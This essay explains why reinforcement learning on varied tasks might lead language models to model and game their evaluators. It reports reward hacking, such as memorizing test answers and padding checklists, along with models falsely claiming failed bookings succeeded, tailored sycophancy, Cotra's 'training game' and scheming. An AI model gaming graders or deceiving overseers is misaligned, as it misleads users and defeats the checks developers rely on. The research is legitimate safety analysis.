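# Why modeling the evaluator may become the simplest way to earn reward across diverse tasks

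## What a model can learn from being scored

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a network to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it answer questions, write software or give advice. They intend high scores to reflect good work, but very different rules for producing answers can earn the same scores.

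A system trained on scores may learn the work its designers wanted, or a set of habits that happen to score well. It may also form a model of the evaluator and learn to produce what the evaluator will approve. Some AI safety researchers argue that this last outcome becomes more likely as training covers more kinds of task, because one model of the evaluator can replace many separate habits.

### From score to behavior

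Researchers call the system in training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for a given input. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the model samples responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to favor the responses with higher rewards. In the notation of the introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives output y to prompt x, and R(x,y) is the reward. Training is meant to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all y of π(y|x)R(x,y).

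One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose four summaries of one patient record earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the first summary has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more likely, the last has −0.3 and becomes less likely, and the middle two have zero and don't contribute to the update. If the first summary was both the most accurate and the longest, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced it, without distinguishing accuracy from length.

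### Who or what does the scoring

An evaluator is whatever scores the output. The most direct kind is a human rater, who grades or compares outputs. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually put a second network, called a reward model, between the raters and the policy (the model being trained). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and the policy then trained against the reward model's score. The usual reward model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. A reward model is thus already a prediction of human approval, fitted to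 a limited set of comparisons.

An automatic test needs no human judgment when it scores an answer. A program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs code to check that it behaves as required. Developers widely regard a test suite's pass or fail as the most reliable reward for software work, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), though a wrong solution can still pass. For tasks with no single right answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option, the rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. Another language model checks the criteria one by one, and the results are combined into a single number. Below, "grader" means any automated evaluator.

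Any of these can approve work that a better judge would reject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and had three stronger models check the same answers against the same rubric. Early in training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, so the gap between approval and quality was much smaller but still there.

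### One assistant, four tasks

Suppose developers train an assistant on medical summaries, code, essays and forecasts, each with its own evaluator. The assistant could learn to do the intended task, which is what the designers wanted done, whether or not the evaluator approves it. It could also learn cue-based shortcuts, which are rules that link a surface feature of one kind of task to approval. Or it could learn a model of the evaluator, which is an internal representation of what the evaluator can see, believes and rewards. The assistant could use this model to predict approval even on a task it has never seen.

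| Task and evaluator | Intended task | A cue-based shortcut | What a model of the evaluator would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summary, scored by a grader with a checklist | Put the finding that matters where a clinician will see it | Name many conditions, drugs and tests | An item counts once it appears anywhere in the text, even if the urgent one comes last |
| Code, scored by a test suite | Software that meets the whole specification | Store the expected answer for each test input | The tests try each feature alone, so faults between features will pass |
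| Essay, scored by a reward model | A sound argument, honest about its doubts | Write at length | This judge prefers firm claims and has no way to check the references |
| Forecast, scored against a recorded outcome | A probability that fits the evidence | Copy a name that appears in the question | The recorded outcome comes from a news article, so the article's version will score even if it is wrong |

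Similar shortcuts have appeared in real experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical consultation, using a weighted sum over a checklist as the reward. Training raised the model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral stands out clearly. The researchers had also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the critical recommendation subtracted only 0.9.

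*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs with visible tests of individual features, and held back a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs in a table. These agents were working toward tests they could see and were not learning from reward, so the result shows that the shortcut is available but does not show that training teaches models to take it.

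The closest evidence for essays comes from fiction and counseling. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies on a reward model's score alone. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" had risen from almost none to about 60%. A general picture of readers seems unlikely to lead to "galactic", which looks like a quirk of one reward model that the policy found by chance.

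These cues depend on the evaluator as much as on the kind of task. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models on mathematics questions and found that an older one favored long-winded answers, while several newer ones penalized them. All five, however, preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Duplicated text had inflated marks from older automatic scoring systems, but it generally lowered marks from the language-model scorer in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026). A policy that learns to write more for one evaluator may therefore lose marks with the next.

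In forecasting, the scoring formula itself can create a shortcut. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tried a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. A model that gives an answer with confidence q earns 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, it does best by stating p, which gives an expected reward of p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.0025 on average, so declining to guess gives up almost no reward. The model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding one point for each correct answer cut that to about 4%. The paper also found that over 40% of its machine-written questions contained their own answers, and that a model trained with these leaks left in got worse at forecasting, perhaps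 because it had learned to copy.

### Three policies with the same reward

Training could leave the assistant with any of three policies. It could learn one or more shortcuts for each kind of task, related only in that each has earned reward. It could do the intended task, writing the summary for the clinician and the code for the user. Or it could aim at predicted approval, working out what the current evaluator will reward and then producing that.

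If the evaluator approves of good work on every training prompt and the cues keep pointing to approval, all three policies earn the same reward. Since reward is the only signal, it gives training no basis for selecting one over the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known small example in which a video game agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, but this could not be distinguished from pursuing the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

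The assistant's policies would also behave differently from one another in new situations. If a new essay judge dislikes length, the shortcut policy keeps padding, the intended-task policy writes what the argument needs, and the approval-aiming policy shortens its essays as soon as it has evidence of the judge's taste. If a program has a fault that the test suite misses, the intended-task policy repairs it, while the approval-aiming policy has no reason to. If nobody is scoring, the intended-task policy carries on as before. It is unclear what the approval-aiming policy would do then, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the approval it was tracking is no longer defined.

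The assumption that the three policies earn equal reward is an idealization. A sufficiently varied set of tasks and judges will include cases where a shortcut fails, and a collection of shortcuts loses reward in those cases unless it adds new ones. An evaluator's mistakes put the intended-task policy at a disadvantage. When the checklist credits a buried referral, the policy that aims at approval can earn that credit with less work, and when the grader marks a right answer wrong, only the intended-task policy loses reward for being right. A real model may also mix the three policies, for instance by relying on habits in ordinary chat and reasoning about graders in coding work.

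### Representing, using and valuing approval

Saying that a model "cares what its evaluator thinks" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the model represents the evaluator, meaning that its internal activity contains information about what the evaluator can see and what it rewards. A stronger claim is that the model uses this representation to choose its behavior, so changing its beliefs about the evaluator would change what it does. The strongest claim is that the model values approval for its own sake.

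A model can represent something without using it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers reading the internal activity of six open models could tell test questions from ordinary user requests well above chance. In one model family, they could do so even before any training on how to behave. Yet the models almost never mentioned being tested, with no sign of it in at least 93.9% of their outputs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a sharper split, in which rewording a set of questions cut one model's accuracy on them from 0.575 to 0.338, but a classifier reading its internal activity still separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly. Both results concern whether a test is under way, which is simpler than what a grader rewards, but the gap between having information and acting on it is the same.

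A model can also earn more reward without representing the evaluator at all. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a coding model may learn to always mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about how the scoring works. The paper reserves the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader and let their beliefs about it guide their behavior. It leaves open whether such a model pursues approval as an end or as a means, say to avoid modification.

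The argument that varied tasks favor modeling the evaluator requires only that the model predict what the evaluator will approve of and act on that prediction. A policy that does this will earn the reward whether the model values approval, values something else that approval protects, or has no values at all. The model's motive would matter a great deal for what it does once nobody is scoring it, but it doesn't affect how simple the policy is during training.

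### What "simplest" could mean

If several policies earn the same reward, the training method's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Inductive bias is the tendency to find some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Training may favor simple rules, and one way to measure a rule's simplicity is its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it.

Suppose a toy judge approves or rejects essays based on 16 yes-or-no features, such as "over 500 words" or "answers an objection". A rule that approves an essay when it has one particular feature takes 4 bits to specify, because 4 bits are enough to pick one item out of 16. A rule that requires two features takes about 7 bits, since there are 120 possible pairs. A table with a separate verdict for every combination of features takes 65,536 bits. If every approved essay in the training set had both of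 the features named above and every rejected essay had neither, all three kinds of rule can fit the data perfectly. A learner biased toward short descriptions will reject the table and the two-feature rule, but it can't choose between "over 500 words" and "answers an objection" by description length alone, because each takes 4 bits.

The number of bits also depends on which features are on the list. A rule based on "a careful reader would be convinced" takes 4 bits if that feature is one of the 16, but many more if the learner has to build the idea from other features. A language model gets something like this list from its pretraining text, so a rule that looks complicated when written out may be short for a network that already has the right concepts.

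"Simplest" can mean fewest bits or least computation. A program that prints a billion digits of pi is short but takes a long time to run. Similarly, the rule "write whatever this judge will approve" may be short to state but require the model to predict the judge's reaction to every new answer. The rule "name more conditions" doesn't require that prediction.

"Simplest" can also mean easiest for training to reach. Reward can strengthen only behavior that the model produces, and Clay and colleagues measured how much this matters by rewarding models for reciting a particular film quotation. A model that produced the line about 3.5% of the time at the start learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. With partial credit for near misses, training could teach behavior that the starting model almost never showed. Training can therefore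 more easily reach policies that start from something the model already does occasionally, or policies where each step toward them earns reward. On the medical checklist of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as the correct decision about urgency. The model can easily produce the reminder from the text it has already read, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it does not reliably have.

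## The case that one model of the judge replaces many shortcuts

A shortcut that works on one kind of task usually doesn't help on the next. An assistant that earns reward for medical summaries by naming many drugs needs a different shortcut for a test suite, and another for essays. The evaluators have more in common than the tasks do, because people write the tests and checklists and supply the ratings. The argument is that, beyond some number of tasks, one model of those people takes fewer bits to specify than all the shortcuts it replaces, and that it also covers unfamiliar tasks.

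*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a recent version of this argument. It contrasts a single goal that applies in every context with "kludges", patchworks of narrower motivations that together earn just as much reward. Training might favor the single goal because reward reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations, or because training tends toward simple solutions. But Redwood Research thinks such goals are far from certain to arise.

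### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on each shortcut working for only a narrow range of tasks, so that the number of shortcuts grows with the variety of tasks. Many shortcuts are this narrow. For instance, putting "galactic" into every story would not have helped a policy earn reward for counseling replies.

The argument also depends on evaluators having similar biases. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform where people compare AI answers, lists several tendencies found across human preference data: people favor longer, better formatted and more agreeable answers, and the opening of an answer can sway them more than the rest. The paper attributes many of these effects to how people judge things in general rather than to annotation mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds biases that psychologists had documented long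 before chatbots, such as giving extra weight to whatever comes first or last, preferring views like one's own, and neglecting later consequences. These biases aren't tied to a particular subject, so a reader who likes firm claims in an essay on taxation may well like them in a medical summary too.

People's preference for longer answers appears to be widespread but weak. In an experiment reported in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model judged pairs of answers by a rule that preferred the longer one. Its verdicts matched 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, a separate collection of human preferences. Guessing would match about half. Knowing only this preference therefore makes a single rater's choices just slightly easier to predict, although reinforcement learning can amplify a slight skew into a large one.

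Automated evaluators fit the assumption less well. A reward model inherits some of its raters' tastes but also has its own quirks, and the reward models that scored mathematics answers differed in how they rated long-winded ones. A test suite has no tastes, but a defender of the argument can reply that somebody wrote the tests, and that a good model of a busy engineer would suggest which faults the tests miss.

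The two assumptions are also in tension. If readers across tasks like length, confidence and agreement, a policy can use the shortcut "write more, sound sure and agree" almost everywhere instead of learning a new one for each task. The argument for modeling the judge is strongest for the reward this shortcut can't earn, in cases where the reader wants a short answer or would notice the bluff.

### Counting the bits

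A calculation with invented numbers shows how the economy is supposed to work. Suppose each shortcut takes c = 300 bits, enough to specify the cue and the kind of task where it applies. Shortcuts for N kinds of task then take N·c bits. A model of the evaluator takes H = 10,000 bits once, plus a = 50 bits per task to fill in who is judging and what they can see, for a total of H + N·a. Assume that the underlying skills, such as knowing a programming language, add the same amount to both totals. The model of the evaluator is shorter when

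H + N·a < N·c, which means N > H/(c − a) = 10,000/250 = 40.

A pretrained network that has learned to predict arguments, reviews and novels probably already has some model of human judgment. Reinforcement learning then only has to connect that model to the choice of output. If specifying the connection takes 500 bits, the crossover falls to 500/250 = 2 tasks.

| Kinds of task | Separate shortcuts (bits) | Evaluator model learned from nothing (bits) | Pointer to an existing evaluator model (bits) |
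|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 10,100 | 600 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,500 |

The result depends heavily on how many bits a shortcut takes. Pretraining also supplies concepts such as "longer" and "more confident", so it should reduce the bits a shortcut needs too. If a shortcut takes 60 bits instead of 300, the crossover with the 500-bit pointer moves from 2 tasks to 50, and if it takes 50 bits or fewer, there is no crossover. The result depends just as much on evaluators sharing habits. If every evaluator needed its own model of h bits, the total would be N·(h + a), which is smaller than the total for 300-bit shortcuts only when h is below 250. Adding tasks would not change which total is smaller, because both would grow in proportion to N.

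Researchers have seen a comparable switch in small networks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on varying numbers of tasks. In one setup, each task was an urn with its own mix of balls, and the network was given a series of draws and had to predict the next. It could memorize the training urns and identify which one the draws came from, or it could count the balls drawn and predict from the counts. The list of urns to memorize grows with each new task, while the counting rule stays the same length. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorized them, and networks trained on many behaved as if they were counting.

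The researchers explained the switch as a trade between fit and complexity. With t for the number of training steps, their formula is

log-odds of memorizing over the general rule = γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much better memorizing fits the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex memorizing is. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. After they fitted γ, α and a third constant that rescales complexity, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions in three kinds of task.

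More tasks raise ΔK and so favor the general rule, as the argument about evaluators requires. More training raises the other term, which favors memorizing. At intermediate levels of task variety, the networks started out closer to the general rule and later switched to memorizing. Wider networks also memorized more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller. Both findings make it harder to apply the argument to very large models with long training runs. However, the time before the networks switched to memorizing grew faster than the number of tasks.

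Counting bits may also be the wrong explanation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studied the same kind of switch in a small transformer and attributed it to the relative speeds at which two parts of the network learned, not to a lack of room for memorizing. If larger models work this way, predictions based on description length could be badly wrong about the crossover point even where they are right about the direction. Neither experiment included a judge with mistaken opinions, and the general rule that won was a good way to do the task.

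### Adding the intended task

Doing what the designers wanted is a general rule as well, and it belongs in the same calculation. Suppose pretraining supplies a notion of good work, so that a pointer to it takes T = 500 bits. Let each task add b = 20 bits, fewer than for the evaluator model, because a prompt usually states what the user wants and seldom describes the judge. This policy loses reward wherever the evaluator errs. To match the reward of a policy that aims at approval, its description must also list those cases, at a charge of, say, 25 bits each. With m errors per task, the total is

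T + N·b + 25·N·m.

At 100 tasks and one error per task, the intended task takes 5,000 bits, against 5,500 for the pointer to the evaluator model. With two errors per task, the intended task takes 7,500. Shortcuts take 30,000 in both cases. At 1,000 tasks the totals are larger but in the same order. With many varied tasks, then, shortcuts take the most bits, and which of the other two policies takes fewer depends on the quality of the evaluators. In this example, the intended task saves 30 bits per task by not having to describe the judge, so it takes more bits than the pointer once errors add more than 30 bits per task.

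Listing the evaluator's errors one at a time makes for a long description. If most of them come from a single habit, such as a liking for firm claims, the policy can instead add one instruction to sound more confident than it is. If that instruction takes 200 bits, the total for 100 tasks would be 2,700 bits, about half the total for the evaluator model. Such a policy would do the intended work with a slight slant. Each further habit would lengthen the description, and so would each exception, such as experts who may dislike bluster or editors who may dislike padding. A long enough list of habits and exceptions amounts to a model of the evaluator.

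A single goal other than approval could also replace the shortcuts. Redwood Research points out that a policy might aim for reward on the whole task, reinforcement of its current action, or influence on the model that developers eventually deploy. These goals are all simple and apply to every task, and they lead to the same behavior over much of training, so simplicity doesn't favor approval over them.

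### When raters disagree

Developers collect ratings from many people, though the calculation treats the evaluator as one judge. Each rating can be written as the quality of the work, plus an error that all raters share, plus an error private to that rater. Suppose an essay deserves 6 points, every rater adds 1 for its confident tone, and private errors are typically 2 points in either direction. A single rating will often fall between 5 and 9. The average of 100 ratings will typically be within 0.2 of 7, because the average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Averaging therefore removes nearly all of the private error but leaves the full point that raters add for confidence.

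Raters who seem to have almost nothing in common can still produce a predictable average. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks for emotional expression, had three annotators rate the same outputs from eight systems. Their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and any two annotators' ratings correlated at only about 0.17. The paper concludes that individual judgments in this task carry almost no shared signal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rating was 0.116, and that of the average of all three was 0.282. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n raters, n·r/(1 + (n − 1)·r), where r is the reliability of a single rating, gives about 0.93 for a hundred raters like these.

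A policy trained on such ratings would gain little from modeling one rater's remaining quirks unless it knew who was rating, but it could gain a lot from modeling the average, which contains both the raters' shared sense of quality and their shared mistakes. Checks on the raters don't reliably separate the two. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, in which case quality control based on agreement won't remove the bias.

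Whether private errors are worth modeling depends on how well the policy can predict its rater's preferences. Suppose half the raters give a left-leaning essay 9 points and a right-leaning one 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a balanced essay 7. If the policy can't predict which kind of rater it has, either slant earns 6 on average, so the balanced essay is better. If it always predicts correctly, it can earn 9 every time by matching the slant to the rater. If it predicts correctly with probability p, matching earns 3 + 6p on average, which beats the balanced essay once p exceeds two thirds. A policy that predicts raters' preferences only moderately well can therefore gain by exploiting errors that would otherwise cancel out.

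Hidden disagreement among raters can change which answer a reward model favors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when a reward model learns from raters whose differences it cannot observe, it implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. If three raters prefer answer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins although most raters prefer A. A policy that can't identify its rater will do best here by giving B, which nobody ranks last, and a good model of the raters as a group would lead it to that answer.

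### Evidence of tailoring

Training can teach a model to treat different raters differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, some users rewarded the model for endorsing harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others proper advice. It learned this even when these users' profiles didn't describe them as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

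In another of their setups, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and no user could see the failure. The model learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip. Because every user shared this weakness, the model didn't need to guess who the user was. Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction for paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so it can use only strategies that work on average. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because the conversation reveals something about them.

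A two-branch rule, "if the profile looks like this, encourage, and otherwise advise", could explain the therapy result without any model of what users think. The researchers compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue. The model's written reasoning nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect what drove the answer. The experiment shows that training can reward a model for telling raters apart, and that a model can learn to do so from a small minority of them.

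Studies of deployed models give better evidence that inferences about a person shape the answer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from each of 38 students, then asked models to explain political policies with and without that history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views on a four-point scale. Having the history made no significant difference by itself, but explanations matched more closely when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Explanations from a model that inferred a student's views very accurately scored a quarter to half a point higher than those from a model that had no idea of them.

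The same study found a different pattern for plain agreement. It used ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted answers that suggested no wrongdoing. Without any history, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the user had revealed, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT 5.1. How well a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference in the two models where the study could test this. For some models, even unrelated conversations with no personal details raised agreement.

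Approving of the user looks like a broad habit that a policy can apply to almost anyone, while matching a person's politics requires some idea of who that person is. Both behaviors appeared in the same models. But the study didn't trace either to reward, and the memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for much of their effect. Later work has left the question largely open. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied the effects of personalized models over time, instructed its models not to speculate about participants beyond the information provided. It therefore didn't test what happens when a model acts on its own inferences about a user, which the paper calls an important area for future research.

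### Cotra's argument about human feedback on diverse tasks

In 2022, before any of these studies, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training on varied tasks would push a capable model toward this kind of understanding. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical company that trains one model, "Alex", to do every kind of research work that a person can do at a computer. Cotra called the method human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex first learns to predict text and other data and to imitate people. It then trains by reinforcement learning on software, mathematics, games, business advice and many other tasks, with rewards based on human judgments and automatic scores. The scenario assumes that this method produces a highly capable system and that the company takes only basic safety measures.

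Cotra's case for general principles starts from pretraining. A model that predicts only one narrow type of text can memorize it, and a model that needs only modest accuracy can rely on crude statistics. Neither method is enough for a model that must predict many types of text very accurately, so training pushes it toward principles such as how causes work and how people think. Cotra expected reinforcement learning on varied, difficult tasks to add to this pressure. Her *Appendices* to the essay, on Cold Takes, apply the point to reward. A model that often meets unfamiliar situations will probably do better by working out how to maximize reward in each one than by following stored heuristics, and its advantage grows with the number of unfamiliar situations.

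The model would learn its raters' psychology because information about them appears throughout its training. Their ratings reflect what they look for, what they fail to notice and which biases they have. The company would also want the model to know that it is an AI, so that it can assist people better, and to be good at machine learning research, which includes designing rewards for models like itself. Cotra compared the model to a student of English literature who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. She argued that withholding this knowledge would be difficult and would remove much of the model's commercial value.

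Cotra then argued that the model would use what it knows. If the raters hold a false belief, an answer that repeats the belief earns more reward than one that corrects it. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would lose reward for reporting that the Earth goes around the Sun. A model can also gain reward by appearing more hardworking or ethical than it is, or by improving the parts of its work that people check at the expense of the parts they don't. Under the resulting policy, which Cotra called "playing the training game", the model makes its behavior look as good as possible to the evaluators and knowingly disregards their intent whenever that earns more reward.

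This argument depends less on simplicity and more on reward than the calculation in bits does. A capable model would have a general strategy because its tasks vary, and because evaluators make mistakes, that strategy would be to seek approval rather than to do the intended task.

### Better raters and more varied data

Hiring better raters may not be enough to make a model honest. Cold Takes considers an elaborate version of this remedy, in which the model answers questions from third-graders while sixth-graders score its honesty, then answers the sixth-graders while ninth-graders score it, and so on. The hope is that the model would learn to always expect a better-informed judge and would find it safest to be honest. Cotra replied that a capable model would know that the sequence has to end. It could always behave as though the most careful raters the company can afford were watching, and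 avoid only the falsehoods that those raters can detect.

Improving a judge can change which behavior earns reward without making the intended behavior earn the most. In the booking experiment, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. Similarly, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, measures that stop a reward model from favoring length can redirect training toward other features that raters like, most probably agreement with the user and expressed confidence. Neither result requires the policy to understand its judges, since trial and error would also find the remaining weakness.

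There is a reasonable case for the other remedy, varied data. Cotra described an agent trained to collect a yellow gem in a maze, which later chose yellow objects over gems. Training with gems of many colors would probably have prevented this. Similarly, if raters differed in their politics and areas of ignorance, the model might gain nothing by exploiting any one rater's errors, and honesty might be the only thing they all reward. Designers could go further and have a Republican score answers that the model gave to a Democrat.

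Cotra accepted part of this. A model that can't tell who will score it may often manipulate less, just as the balanced essay scores best when the rater is hidden. But she expected the model to pick up cues about what kind of person is likely to be scoring, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. Using varied raters removes only the errors they don't share, and only as long as the model can't identify the raters.

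She also thought that more varied tasks could make matters worse. With a narrow set of tasks, designers might be able to ensure that a simple rule such as "be helpful, honest and harmless" always earns the most reward. A wide set that includes deliberately tricky cases gives the model constant practice in working out what kind of situation it is in and which behavior will earn reward there.

### Why honesty can at best tie

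A policy that plays the training game can give the honest answer whenever it expects honesty to earn the most reward. If its predictions are right, it never earns less than the honest policy, and it earns more wherever the evaluators reward a falsehood. Cotra concluded that the honest policy could earn as much only if training contained no situation in which the model could recognize that dishonesty would earn more. Even then, the two policies would earn the same reward, so reward would not favor honesty, and Cotra doubted that inductive bias would.

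Playing the training game earns more than honesty only if the player predicts the evaluators accurately. Imagine 1,000 training situations where the highest-scoring answer always earns 1 point. The evaluators wrongly give the honest answer nothing in 10 of them, so an honest policy earns 990 points and a perfect player earns 1,000. A player that gets those 10 right but misjudges 2% of the other 990, trying a deception that earns nothing, earns only about 980. To beat the honest policy, it must misjudge fewer than about 1% of them. It must be even more accurate if the evaluators make fewer mistakes or penalize deception. A cautious player could avoid most of these losses by staying honest whenever it was unsure, but it would then behave differently from the honest policy in very few training situations.

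Developers can also try to close the gap with "inoculation prompting", which Redwood Research mentions. They tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. A model that follows instructions can then earn the same reward as one that aims for approval, because exploiting the grader's mistakes is now part of what the designers asked for.

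## How reinforcement learning could spread reasoning about the grader

Training may never reach a rule, even one that is short to describe. Reinforcement learning starts from what a pretrained model already does and changes it step by step, so the outcome depends on which patterns of thought appear early, how much reward comes with them, and how fast the alternatives improve.

### Selection by reward

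The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, likens training to natural selection among patterns of thought. A pattern that tends to come with high reward becomes more common and gains influence over the model's later behavior. The pattern's content affects its spread only through the behavior it leads to. The thoughts "the checklist gives credit for naming drugs" and "this patient needs a doctor today" can both spread if each tends to precede a high-scoring summary.

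A schemer, meaning a model that seeks reward now to pursue some other goal after deployment, can do as well under this kind of selection as a model that simply wants reward or one that acts on a patchwork of habits. Redwood Research suggests that schemers may be at a disadvantage because they need an extra step of reasoning to check that seeking reward still serves their long-term goal. Training never relies on that step, so the model might lose it.

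Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes this kind of selection exactly. For any trait that an observer can read off a model's outputs,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, trait),

where w is an output's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. If half of all outputs have a trait, and a training step makes those outputs 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not mention the trait.

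The researchers tested the Price equation on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it ignored them. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so the model learned to follow hints only where doing so increased its reward. The equation's running total differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. However, the equation accounts for changes between one version of a model and the next, and can't forecast a whole training run by itself.

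Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at forecasting. Before reinforcement learning, the company measured the share π of a model's answers that showed a behavior, and the number of standard deviations g by which their rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. It then predicted the behavior's log-odds L, which is ln(π/(1 − π)), from

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

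where κη is a constant fitted once on a single run. The equation correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation for reward itself, using the same constant, predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the best the starting model could do in several tries, managed 0.46. The behaviors that Reflection AI set out to suppress in this way were mostly matters of style, such as needless formatting. Reasoning about a grader is harder to observe and might not follow the same rule.

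### Meinke's toy model

Reflection AI's equation describes one behavior at a time. In *Physics of RL*, Meinke (2026) examines what happens when reasoning about the grader competes with ordinary skill across many training environments at once, where an environment is a kind of task together with its evaluator. The equations below follow from Meinke's stated assumptions and may differ in detail from the original formulas.

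The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two groups. In some attempts the system reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and in the rest it doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts with reasoning about the grader, s their average reward, and l the average reward of the other attempts. Meinke calls l the "local skill", because it comes from habits that may work only in one environment. Expected reward is then

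R = p·s + (1 − p)·l.

Write p as σ(z), using the logistic function again, so that training can move z freely while p stays between 0 and 1. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the push that training exerts on z is

dR/dz = p(1 − p)(s − l).

The last factor is the skill gap, so reasoning about the grader spreads only where it earns more reward than working without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the pattern is very rare, because there are few attempts to reinforce, and largest when p is one half, so growth starts slowly and speeds up.

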